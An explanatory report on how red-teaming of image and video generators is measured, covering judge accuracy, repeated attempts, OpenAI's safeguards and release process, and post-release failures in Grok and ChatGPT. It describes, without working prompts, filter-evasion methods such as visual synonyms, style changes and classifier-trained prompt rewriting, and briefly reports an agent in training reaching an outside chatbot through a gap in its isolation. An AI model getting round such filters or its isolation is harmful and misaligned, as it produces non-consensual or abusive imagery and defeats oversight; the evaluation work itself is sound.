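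Repeated attempts can make an even bigger difference. *Comparison requires valid measurement* discusses an attack on the chatbot Llama 2 that had a reported success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for a rival method. The rival got one response per prompt. The winner got 392 and needed only its best one to succeed. With that many attempts, even a prompt that works 1% of the time is almost certain to work at least once:

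1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The Microsoft researchers also tested repeating plain requests without any special attack method. They sent 160 requests to a version of Llama 2 and collected 50 responses to each, using a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported success rates of 31% with one response per request and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, although it used a different judge. Tests of a new attack on an image generator should therefore include a comparison with making the same plain request 50 times.

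Some of those 160 "harmful" requests weren't harmful either. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests about politics. So a chatbot can get a high failure rate by answering reasonable questions.

### Two kinds of mistake

A judge can flag a harmless output or miss a violation. Precision and recall measure these mistakes separately:

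precision = violations correctly flagged ÷ all outputs flagged

recall = violations correctly flagged ÷ all real violations

Kharlapenko and colleagues tried several judges on 189 images from DALL·E 3, 53 of which human raters had labelled as explicit nudity. The counts of flagged images below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Images flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall | Apparent success rate |
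|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 53 | 53 | – | – | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written criteria | 55 | 37 | 67% | 70% | 29% |
| NudeNet | 6 | 4 | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| InternVL2 | 120 | 42 | 35% | 79% | 63% |

NudeNet and Gemini had the same precision, but NudeNet missed 49 of the 53 violations. InternVL2, a general model that can interpret images, found more violations than Gemini but also wrongly flagged 78 other images. Gemini's total was almost right because its 18 false alarms nearly cancelled out its 16 misses. The total could easily be further off on another set of images.

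*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a formula for the effect of these errors on the average measured rate:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags. Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs are violations, and the judge flags 90% of violations and 5% of harmless outputs. The measured attack success rate is then 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%, and roughly five out of six apparent successes are false. As generators get safer, false alarms make up a larger share of the measured successes unless the judge improves too.

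Using the same judge for two systems can also make one look worse than the other when both fail equally often. In the paper's example, two chatbots each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from both. But it raises more false alarms for one chatbot and misses more violations by the other, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. Researchers have seen a similar problem with the chatbot Claude 2.1, where two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer for a harmful one. An image judge might likewise do worse on a generator whose images tend to look painted than on one whose images look like photographs.

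### How RISE's developers checked their judge

Kharlapenko and colleagues collected human labels for about 1,300 images from several generators. Raters sorted the images into three categories: explicit violation, borderline, and weak or no violation. Only explicit violations counted as successful attacks. Where the researchers wanted repeated labels, three or four people rated each image independently.

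The raters all came from the research team and received very little guidance. Outsiders might have counted different outputs as violations. The team also wrote the criteria that Gemini applied, so Gemini and the raters may have agreed partly because both reflected the team's idea of a violation. But the team had no obvious reason to be lenient, since strict labels also lowered the success rate of its own method.

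Agreement among the raters (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, depending on the generator. It was lower for other content from DALL·E 3, at 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. When raters disagree this much about hate, some of an automatic judge's apparent mistakes reflect that disagreement.

The next table compares the judges on nudity from DALL·E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

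| Judge | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written criteria | 67% / 70% | 56% / 91% | 68% / 71% |
| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 17% / 5% | 71% / 24% |
| InternVL2 | 35% / 79% | 29% / 95% | 33% / 95% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% / 11% | 28% / 77% | 63% / 57% |
| Q16-CLIP | 27% / 57% | 22% / 9% | 80% / 19% |

Gemini had the best balance on all three generators. The older judges were also inconsistent across generators. CLIP-NSFW found 77% of the violations from Nano Banana 2 but only 11% of those from DALL·E 3, so a judge's results on one generator don't reliably predict its results on another. However, the sets for the two newer generators contained only 21 or 22 real violations each, so one more missed image would lower a judge's recall by almost five percentage points.

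The researchers also added extra images that Gemini had scored highly. This helped settle difficult cases, but the sample therefore contained relatively few violations that Gemini had scored low. Gemini's real recall is probably lower than the table's figure as a result.

Even with a single judge, the result depends on the score at which an output counts as a violation. In a set of 582 images, 216 (37%) were explicit violations. With a cut-off of 0.7, Gemini had a precision of 70% and a recall of 84%, which would give an apparent success rate of about 45%. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 increased precision to 95% but reduced recall to 39%, and the apparent success rate would fall to about 15%.

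Researchers sometimes report only how often a judge agrees with people. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled a random sample of 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and discussed their disagreements. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with their verdict on 59.0% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. Agreement rates are useful for rejecting the worst judge, but they combine false alarms and misses in one number. If only one image in ten were unsafe, a judge that called everything safe would agree with people 90% of the time.

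### What was left of earlier success rates

Kharlapenko and colleagues reran several older attack methods and scored the results with their own judge. Two of the methods had exploited the mistakes of a weak judge. One, called Curiosity, had a success rate of 100% according to the classifier it was trained to satisfy, and 0% according to Gemini. For the other, modelled on a published system called FGPI, successes fell from 55 of 75 prompts to five.

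By contrast, the researchers roughly reproduced the published results of three other methods, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, on older open models, with success rates from 92% to 100%. On DALL·E 3, human reviewers confirmed no violations, and the methods' own judges found none either. Better judging therefore can't explain the drop, which happened because DALL·E 3 was much harder to attack.

The reruns are good evidence that weak judges can inflate a success rate, but much weaker evidence that any particular published figure was wrong. FGPI's developers reported 85.71% on DALL·E 3, but they had not released their code or training data, and the comparison above used an open image model. RPG-RT's developers reported 31.33%, using ten prompts that they did not publish. Companies also change their filters, so an attack may have worked when its developers tested it and failed later.

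RISE did better under the same scoring, both during its search and when it reused its five best strategies. In the nudity results below, each prompt had three chances to produce a violation.

| Generator | Search: judge | Search: confirmed by people | Best strategies: judge | Best strategies: confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84% | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28% | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
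| GPT-Image-2 | 2.32% | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |

Human reviewers rejected almost half of the attacks on DALL·E 3 that Gemini had judged successful in the final phase, even though the team had chosen Gemini as the judge for its accuracy. The reviewers seem to have looked only at images that Gemini had flagged, so the confirmed rates leave out any violations it missed. If images were counted instead of prompts, the 13.33% success rate would be between 4.4% and 13.33%, depending on how many of the three images from each successful prompt were violations.

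The researchers give no margins of error for the final rates, each of which comes from roughly 500 prompts. If those prompts were independent, the 3.27% for GPT-Image-2 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 5%. The real uncertainty is greater because all the prompts came from five strategies, and another run might find better or worse ones. The rates also apply to an attacker who has already made 2,500 calls to the generator looking for weaknesses, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary customers see nudity.

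For other types of harm, the researchers usually checked a sample and multiplied the judge's success rate by its precision. On Nano Banana 2, for example, the judge counted 54.9% of the graphic-violence prompts as successes, but its precision was 38%, so the adjusted rate was 20.9%. This is an approximation, because the precision applies to images and the success rate to prompts. Applied to the nudity results as a rough check, the same calculation gives 8.8% for Nano Banana 2 and 3.4% for GPT-Image-2, close to the confirmed rates, but 16.4% for DALL·E 3, about three percentage points too high.

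### Changing only the judge

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, scored several attack methods with three judges. They looked for prompts that seem harmless but lead to harmful images, in 11 categories of harm. An older method called ART attacked the commercial Stable Diffusion service with these results:

| Judge | ART's average success rate |
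|---|---|
| Gemma, a small general model from Google | 40.14% |
| LLaVA Guard, a safety model | 30.05% |
| Google's SafeSearch | 0.61% |

The researchers' own method, AdvPIE, had success rates of 50.45%, 38.00% and 1.15% under the three judges. AdvPIE scored higher than ART with every judge, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the rates. But Gemma also guided AdvPIE's search, which could give AdvPIE an advantage when Gemma is the judge.

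Ma and colleagues attribute SafeSearch's low figures to its narrow coverage, mainly adult content and violence, and its caution about flagging images. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because SafeSearch's figure was 3.50% and Gemma's was 37.67% in a separate test of AdvPIE that covered only sexual content, on an open image model.

The success rate from human judgments also depends on how votes are counted. Three trained annotators examined 220 prompt-image pairs for each method and image model. On the open model FLUX, AdvPIE's success rate was 2.0% when all three annotators had to count an attack as successful, 11.0% when two had to, and 37.0% when only one had to. A company that didn't state its voting rule could report almost any of these figures as "human-verified". Gemma's rate for AdvPIE on FLUX was 58.71%, but it isn't directly comparable because the automatic test used three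 images per prompt, while the annotators judged one image at a time.

If a company uses the same model as both safeguard and judge, the judge will also miss whatever the safeguard misses. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) created 36,000 images of prohibited content while varying harmless details of the scenes. Classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. The researchers then trained a language model on these failures to rewrite prompts, which made the resulting images up to six times as likely to escape detection.

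The rewritten prompts also worked on commercial products. Xie and colleagues report that the prompts raised the chance of getting a prohibited image from DALL·E 3 from zero to more than 50%. RISE's confirmed rate on DALL·E 3 was 13.33%. The newer attack may be better, but the gap could also come from differences in the prompts, the number of attempts or the definition of a violation, or from a change in DALL·E 3's filters. RISE may also have missed some weaknesses because it searched for images that Gemini would flag, so a prohibited image that Gemini failed to flag would have looked like a failed attack.

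### Reading the Sora 2 scores

OpenAI tested Sora 2's safeguards on both unsafe and harmless videos. For violence and gore, the safeguards blocked 95.1% of the unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. Both figures are necessary, because a useless filter that blocked every video would also catch all the unsafe ones.

In the real product, a prompt filter could stop a request earlier, or the model might produce something milder. Suppose the earlier safeguards stopped nine out of ten gory requests and half of the rest led to gory videos. If the output checks then missed 4.9% of those videos, about 0.25% of the original requests would succeed. The first two numbers are invented, and OpenAI's card does not give the real ones.

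The scores don't include precision either, meaning the share of blocked videos that are actually unsafe, which depends on how common unsafe videos are. If 100 out of 100,000 finished videos were gory, the safeguards would block about 95 of them along with about 3,000 harmless videos, so about 97% of the blocked videos would be harmless. The real share is probably lower, because the harmless videos in OpenAI's test came from adversarial prompts and were presumably harder to recognise as harmless than a birthday party or a landscape. But a horror director's legitimate work may look a lot like the test videos.

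For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI divided the number of unsafe images by the number of adversarial prompts, which gave 1.09%. This isn't directly comparable to the 4.9% that Sora 2's safeguards missed for violence, because most of the image prompts led to safe pictures and never tested the filters. Among the prompts that the safeguards blocked or that led to an unsafe image, the unsafe share was 4.7%. This still isn't the same measure as recall, since some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless images.

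Changing the denominator also changes which categories look worst. Among prompts that were either blocked or led to an unsafe image, the safeguards failed on 0.6% of those about sexual content and 22% of those about wrongdoing. The published percentages fit a set of 245 prompts about wrongdoing, of which 25 were blocked and seven led to unsafe images. OpenAI's headline figure of 2.86% for that category is correct, but comparing the seven failures with the 25 blocked prompts is a better measure of how well the filters work. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

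### Three tries at a filter

A user who fails once can try again. If a filter blocks 95.1% of gory videos and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three gory videos gets through is:

1 − 0.951³ ≈ 0.14

That is 14%, almost three times the single-attempt figure. After ten attempts it would be 39%, and after fifty, 92%.

Repeated attempts on a filter are often not independent in the way that dice rolls are. For example, a filter might always miss gore in one visual style and always catch it in others. Repeating a request in the same style would then give the same result every time. If 4.9% of requests were in the style the filter misses, the success rate would be 4.9% after one attempt and still 4.9% after three.

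Most filters are probably somewhere between these extremes. When the Microsoft researchers gave a chatbot the same prompts many times, the chance of success varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Making the responses more random hardly changed the average success rate of a single attempt, except at the highest settings. But it gave more prompts a small chance of success, so more of them succeeded at least once in 49 attempts. The average success rate of a single attempt is therefore not enough to predict whether a persistent user will succeed.

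If people only repeat requests, differences between the requests bring the three-attempt figure below 14%. But a user who notices which version came closest and revises it has a better chance on the next attempt, so the true figure could be well above 14%. Account suspensions lower the figure by ending the series early. Developers can measure all this directly by giving testers a fixed number of attempts and reporting how many succeed by the first, third and tenth.

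### What no failures can mean

A red team that runs 1,000 tests and finds no violations could still be testing a tool with a true violation rate above zero. If that rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. For any reasonably large number of tests n with no violations, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

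Researchers who study drug safety use this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases doesn't show a drug is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. In red teaming, the thoroughness of the search depends largely on the judge's recall. If the judge catches 70% of violations, the limit after 1,000 clean tests rises from 0.3% to about 0.43%. If the judge catches only 8%, as NudeNet did on DALL·E 3, the limit is almost 4%.

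The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of different ages and sexes. If the 1,000 tests cover ten kinds of harm equally, each kind has only 100 tests and an upper limit of about 3%. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed no unsafe images in the extremism category. The published percentages fit a set of 39 prompts, so the true rate of unsafe images for such prompts could be as high as 7%.

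Similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. A thousand images from 100 prompts may be little better than 100 tests if each prompt nearly always gives the same result. Tests that engineers have already used to adjust the filter are also weaker evidence, because the filter may now be tuned to catch those particular prompts.

Even a very low failure rate can matter for a popular tool. People create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image tools, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). If one in 100,000 of those images came from an attempt to produce gore, there would be 30,000 attempts a week, and a failure rate of 0.3% would let 90 through.

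The limit of 0.3% applies only to requests like those in the sample. A thousand single English prompts without a successful attack would not show how the tool handles requests in Bengali, uploaded photographs or a series of edits like those that worked on the first Sora.

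## How findings become safeguards and affect the release

When a red teamer reports a failure, the developer's staff first check it against the company's rules. In 2023, people testing DALL·E 3 got it to draw recognisable public figures without typing their names. OpenAI's guidelines already called for removing such names from requests, so staff could treat the result as a fault in the safeguards. If no rule had covered it, they would have had to write one or decide that the picture was acceptable. After this check, staff can turn the example into a repeatable test, fix the filters or the model, and run the test again. Ahmad and colleagues point out that for some rules, the fix may be closer monitoring of accounts rather than a change to the generator.

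Some findings require little fixing. DALL·E 3's testers tried to produce fake official documents and concluded that it was bad at this and that other software still did it better. Even so, the version OpenAI released refused a sample request for a birth certificate.

Other findings can remain unresolved at release. DALL·E 3's testers found that asking for a different visual style could make fictitious events look more believable and get around some refusals. The DALL·E 3 system card mentions plans to flag photorealistic images for review and to trace images back to the generator, but no fix that solved the problem before release.

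### Turning DALL·E 3's findings into tests

ChatGPT's language model wrote the requests that reached DALL·E 3, so OpenAI could test the safeguards at that step. According to Ahmad and colleagues, staff picked some of the problem areas that red teamers had found and had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones the red teamers had used. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether ChatGPT's language model refused each prohibited prompt or rewrote it enough to comply with the rules.

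The check took place before DALL·E 3 drew anything, so OpenAI could repeat it after each change to ChatGPT's instructions without generating images or asking people to look at them. But the test would miss a rewritten prompt that looked harmless and still produced a bad picture. GPT-4 also wrote the test prompts, graded the results and was the basis of the chatbot under test, so a weakness in GPT-4 could have affected all three.

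OpenAI also tested the finished images for public figures. GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for them. A program then looked for faces in the resulting images, GPT-4 tried to identify them, and people reviewed the labels. With an early version of DALL·E 3, 2.5% of the images contained a public figure. OpenAI then added refusals, a longer blocklist and an output classifier, and the share fell to zero.

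OpenAI also tested 500 less explicit prompts from early users that were likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still produced one. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts, the image component blocked another 29.0%, and the remaining 36.5% or so led to pictures without a public figure. OpenAI didn't report how many of the blocked requests were legitimate, so it is hard to tell how much the improvement restricted legitimate use.

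OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* credits both the early users and the red teamers with finding gaps in the company's safety systems, including unusual cases that led to sexual images.

### Patching a phrase or removing a feature

The quickest fix is to add a word to a blocklist. DALL·E 3's testers showed the weakness of blocklists with "visual synonyms", which are harmless words for things that look like the prohibited content. A developer can block each word as testers report it, but attackers can keep finding others. OpenAI concluded that input classifiers needed other protections behind them.

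A filter that checks the finished picture covers more cases than one that checks the prompt, because it doesn't depend on how the user words the request. Removing a feature prevents more misuse still, but it also prevents legitimate uses of that feature. If a tool doesn't accept video uploads, for example, nobody can use it to turn an uploaded video into a deepfake.

OpenAI used all these kinds of repair and restriction for its two video generators:

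| Measure | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filters and blocklists | Changes based on red-team findings, with some blocked terms from early users | Further changes based on red-team findings |
| Classifier thresholds | Stricter for uploaded images than for text, with extra strictness for uploads showing people | Further changes, with stricter limits for users who might be under 18 |
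| Limits on uploads | People's images only for a subset of users, and no images of minors in that trial | No photorealistic people in uploaded images at launch |
| Features withheld at launch | General access to uploads of people | Making a video from another video, and making videos of public figures from text |
| Access | Adults only | By invitation at first |

Of Sora's safeguards, the filters are the most clearly linked to testing. Red teamers found gaps in how Sora checked uploads and edits, and OpenAI strengthened those checks before release. The company also tightened moderation of uploads showing people "based on findings" from its evaluation of nudity and suggestive content.

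OpenAI gave more general reasons for withholding features. It let only some Sora users upload media showing people because of the potential for abuse, and it kept video-to-video generation out of Sora 2 at launch to reduce the risks of deception and misuse of likeness. Earlier red teaming had shown that people could turn harmless uploads into prohibited videos. This may have influenced the Sora 2 decision, but the Sora 2 card doesn't make that connection.

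For professionals, a missing feature can be worse than a bad filter, which at least lets them try another clip. A film-maker who had used the first Sora to extend their own footage couldn't do that with Sora 2 at launch, even if everyone in the footage was a consenting, paid actor. If a company later restores a feature, as OpenAI did with photographs of people, it has to run the tests that the restriction had made unnecessary.

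A refusal makes even less sense when the request is innocent and the problem comes from the model. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures in response to ordinary requests, especially requests for pictures of women. When the output classifier flagged a picture, OpenAI's system generated a new one from the same prompt, using the classifier to steer it away from sexual content. On a set of prompts designed to cause this problem, the share of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7%. The user got a picture instead of a refusal, although generating everything twice would take more computation for video.

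Fixes can introduce new faults. The people in early users' pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to vague requests. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that didn't need any. One rewritten prompt described a palace full of tiny potato kings, with a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman standing among the potato citizens. A designer who needed a picture without people would have to start again.

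A fix to one product may not carry over to the next. Early users of DALL·E 3 got nude images with prompts that used a particular professional setting, and OpenAI used those examples to improve the system. A year later, red teamers found that the same kind of setting weakened Sora's safeguards against sexual content. A company should therefore keep old attacks and try them on each new generator, including in forms the earlier product didn't support.

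### Better filters and stricter filters

A stricter threshold reduces misses at the cost of more false alarms, but retraining the classifier can sometimes reduce both.

OpenAI originally labelled the training images for DALL·E 3's classifier for "racy" images, meaning nudity and sexual content, by checking the prompts that produced them. A prohibited prompt can lead to a harmless picture, so this method could train the classifier to label harmless pictures as racy. OpenAI corrected the labels using a Microsoft image-checking service, after people had examined 1,024 images to choose a suitable cut-off.

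The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To train it on these, OpenAI took harmless images and pasted a racy one over a fifth of each. It made a matching set with harmless images pasted in the same places, so that the classifier couldn't just learn to recognise pasted pictures. In use, the new version checked three parts of each image instead of only the centre.

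| Test | Original classifier | Improved classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Racy images caught in a general test set | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Harmless images wrongly flagged in that set | 22.3% | 10.4% |
| Racy images caught in early-user data | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Racy images caught in a difficult set of 64 | 1 | 50 |

The improved classifier halved the false alarms in the general set and still caught almost as many racy images there. In the other two sets, it caught far more. Changing the threshold alone probably would not have produced these results.

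OpenAI also scored how well the classifiers separated racy images from harmless ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The original classifier scored 98.4 on a set labelled as red-team data but only 63.7 on the early-user data. Testing only on the red-team set would have given OpenAI little reason to improve the classifier.

### Sora's under-18 classifier

The table gives OpenAI's full counts for Sora's under-18 classifier, which was supposed to flag only realistic children.

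| Type of image | Images tested | Flagged as real children | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
| Fictional adults | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |
| Fictional children | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |

The card appears to swap the accuracy figures for the two groups of adults. It lists 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictional ones, but the counts give 97.37% and 99.27%, respectively. By those counts, the classifier misclassified realistic adults as children almost four times as often as the listed figure implies.

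The classifier's mistakes matter to actors and the people who film them, because Sora refused to animate an uploaded image if the classifier detected a child in it. The error rate was presumably higher for 19-year-old actors than for 60-year-old actors and may have varied by race, but Sora's system card doesn't break down the 36 mistakes by age or race.

Illustrators and animators would have had much more trouble. Someone who uploaded ten drawings of different children could expect Sora to reject about three of them. Typed requests were less restricted, because a reference to a child only made the filters for sexual, violent and self-harm content stricter. A request for an animated child eating breakfast would probably have been accepted, but one for a fairy tale with a hungry wolf might have been blocked.

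OpenAI could have identified more real children with a stricter threshold, but it published results for only one setting, so the number of extra false alarms is unknown. If, for example, a stricter threshold had halved the number of missed children from 34 to 17 and increased the false alarms in every group by half, the classifier would have flagged 46% of the fictional children and 3.9% of the realistic adults. Across the whole test set, it would have made about 183 more false alarms to identify 17 more children, or roughly 11 for each additional child. A developer might still choose the stricter setting, but an animator whose tool rejected almost half of their child characters would probably stop using it.

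Of the classifier's 366 false alarms, 323 involved fictional children. In those cases, it judged the age correctly but mistook the child for a real one. A better fix may be to teach it to distinguish drawings from photographs, which could remove most of the false alarms without making it less strict about age. OpenAI would then need to test for the opposite mistake, because the classifier would let through any photograph of a real child that it mistook for a drawing.

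### Who can delay or stop a release

Red teamers can recommend a delay, but the developer decides. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most serious risks from its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Outside testers have no formal role in this process.

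In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the board committee still oversees them. If the evidence falls short of its standard, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

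Before a release, staff run more safety evaluations. The most advanced models also face automated attacks, and outside organisations test the most capable ones. After release, the company looks for misuse across accounts and investigates failed safeguards even if nobody was harmed.

The report's description of these stages doesn't mention image, video or audio generators. Its examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their restrictions. It is therefore unclear whether a new video generator would go through the same review, or who would decide on its release if its main fault was producing fake nudes.

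OpenAI assessed the first Sora under the four categories its framework tracked at the time: persuasion; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and a model's ability to act on its own. It found no evidence of significant risk in the last three, and treated impersonation and misinformation as possible persuasion risks. A faulty nudity filter or a close copy of an illustrator's style doesn't fit naturally into any of the four. Neither Sora card names who approved the release.

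Outside generative media, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an agent in training had sent questions to an external chatbot through a gap in its isolation. By contrast, the cards for DALL·E 3, Sora and Sora 2 describe repairs and restrictions but no release that OpenAI postponed because of a test. Sora's stricter moderation of uploads showing people is the clearest example in those cards of a test result leading to a restriction.

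Developers also decide how much of a fix to include at launch. OpenAI tested several ways of making DALL·E 3's pictures of people more varied, and scored how closely the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. The scores are only meaningful relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8, new instructions scored 64.0, and new instructions plus a second rewriting step with a specially trained model scored 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because the second step would have made the product slower and more complicated.

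That may have been a reasonable choice, but users and testers had no agreed standard to judge it by. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers. The Sora cards report how often the filters failed, but not what failure rate would have delayed the release. For example, if OpenAI had committed in advance to postponing Sora 2 should its safeguards miss more than 2% of gory videos, the 4.9% they missed in its own evaluation would have delayed the release.

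## What testing before release has missed

Between November 2025 and October 2026, campaign groups, journalists and security researchers tested generators that xAI, OpenAI and Google had already released. They worked without the developers' help and found that the tools could still produce sexual, violent or racist material.

A failure that appears after release can have four causes. Testers may not have looked for it, or they may have found it and managers accepted the risk. Engineers may have fixed the reported examples but not the underlying weakness, or the product may have changed after testing. Broader testing would help with problems nobody had looked for, but not with risks the company knowingly accepted.

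### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also works inside his social network, X. The Independent reported that on 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs, including by undressing the people in them. A flood of sexualised images began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

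The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated how many sexualised images Grok posted publicly on X over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It took a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period and, with the help of an AI tool, classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all the images, this gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

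Because the sample was so large, the main figure has a sampling error of only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on just 101 images, so, allowing only for sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition matters much more. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach scene would qualify. The group didn't look at the prompts, so its total combines altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. MLex's headline calls all 3 million images "deepfakes", but the sample isn't enough to establish that.

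Other counts were also very high. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud examined 20,000 Grok images for the nonprofit AI Forensics and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. The sample started on 25 December, four days before the editing feature was released, and the headline percentages combine images from before and after the release. Comparing the two periods could help show how much the feature contributed.

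On 9 January xAI limited image editing to paying users, which Engadget said merely made the problem "a premium feature". Five days later, after several governments had opened investigations, X restricted edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal, according to Futurism. The separate Grok app reportedly kept producing them.

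Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) also describes two rounds of tests by reporters. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and for 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, five days later, even when the reporters said the subjects had not consented. The difference between the two rounds could be due to chance.

xAI doesn't appear to have published any tests of the editing feature from before its launch. The new feature helps explain why the images appeared when they did, but not why Grok had so little to stop them. Simple requests were enough, according to SpaceDaily, so a red teamer would probably have found the problem within minutes. Either nobody looked or somebody decided to go ahead anyway, and the public record doesn't show which.

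xAI had already accepted some sexual content when it added a "Spicy Mode" for adult material in August 2025, as TechSpot reported. Managers would therefore have learned nothing new from a test that only checked whether Grok could produce nudity. They needed to know whether it would undress a real person without consent or sexualise a child.

### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT and Grok

In 2026, Mindgard, a British company that sells red teaming, reported two failures in ChatGPT and one in Grok. *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* covers the earliest, and *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* covers the other two.

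| Tool and output | Found | Reported | Published | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: sexualised images of invented and real people | 1 January | 28 January | 19 February | OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but a variation still worked |
| ChatGPT: graphic violence, nudity and sexual violence | Early May | May | June | OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but variations still worked |
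| Grok: sexual and violent images | 11 June | 12 June | 14 July | An automated reply |

In the second ChatGPT case, the testers hadn't specifically asked for violence or sex. ChatGPT produced images that looked like crime-scene photographs, while Grok's response to the same technique was more like a horror film or a men's magazine. Mindgard says that the technique also worked on other companies' models, so those companies probably missed it too.

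Mindgard did not report how many attempts each result took. Axios reporters tried the technique for *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, and Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually produce prohibited content. Both accounts may be accurate if the technique works only occasionally. Grok's developer, by then called SpaceXAI, did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

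The ChatGPT cases are the best evidence here of repairs that did not generalise, because the same thing happened twice within six months. Mindgard, which has only an outside view of OpenAI, suspects that the company added a simple classifier in June and left the model's underlying tendency alone. The repair may also have made the attack much rarer without stopping it. Mindgard would need to publish success rates from before and after the change to distinguish a failed repair from a partial one.

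The cases also involve a risk that OpenAI seems to have accepted. Its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed that the company relies mainly on filters to block the sexual images its model can produce. That may be a reasonable design, but anyone who gets past the filters can get such images.

### A new attack on newer models

In October 2026 researchers, apparently from a group called White Circle, reported that they could get nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models. *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026), a summary of an Ars Technica article, says the method worked fairly consistently but gives no success rate. Neither company had explained what it would do about the problem.

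Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had published much more reassuring results for ChatGPT Images 2.5. An unsafe image would have reached the user for 0.52% of adversarial sexual prompts, compared with 1.04% for a second version of the model and 2.07% for the previous generation, Images 2.0. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, with one, two and four unsafe images. The counts are too small to establish that the new models were safer, and OpenAI reports that the differences were not statistically significant. Even with one failure in 193, the true rate for similar prompts could be almost 3%.

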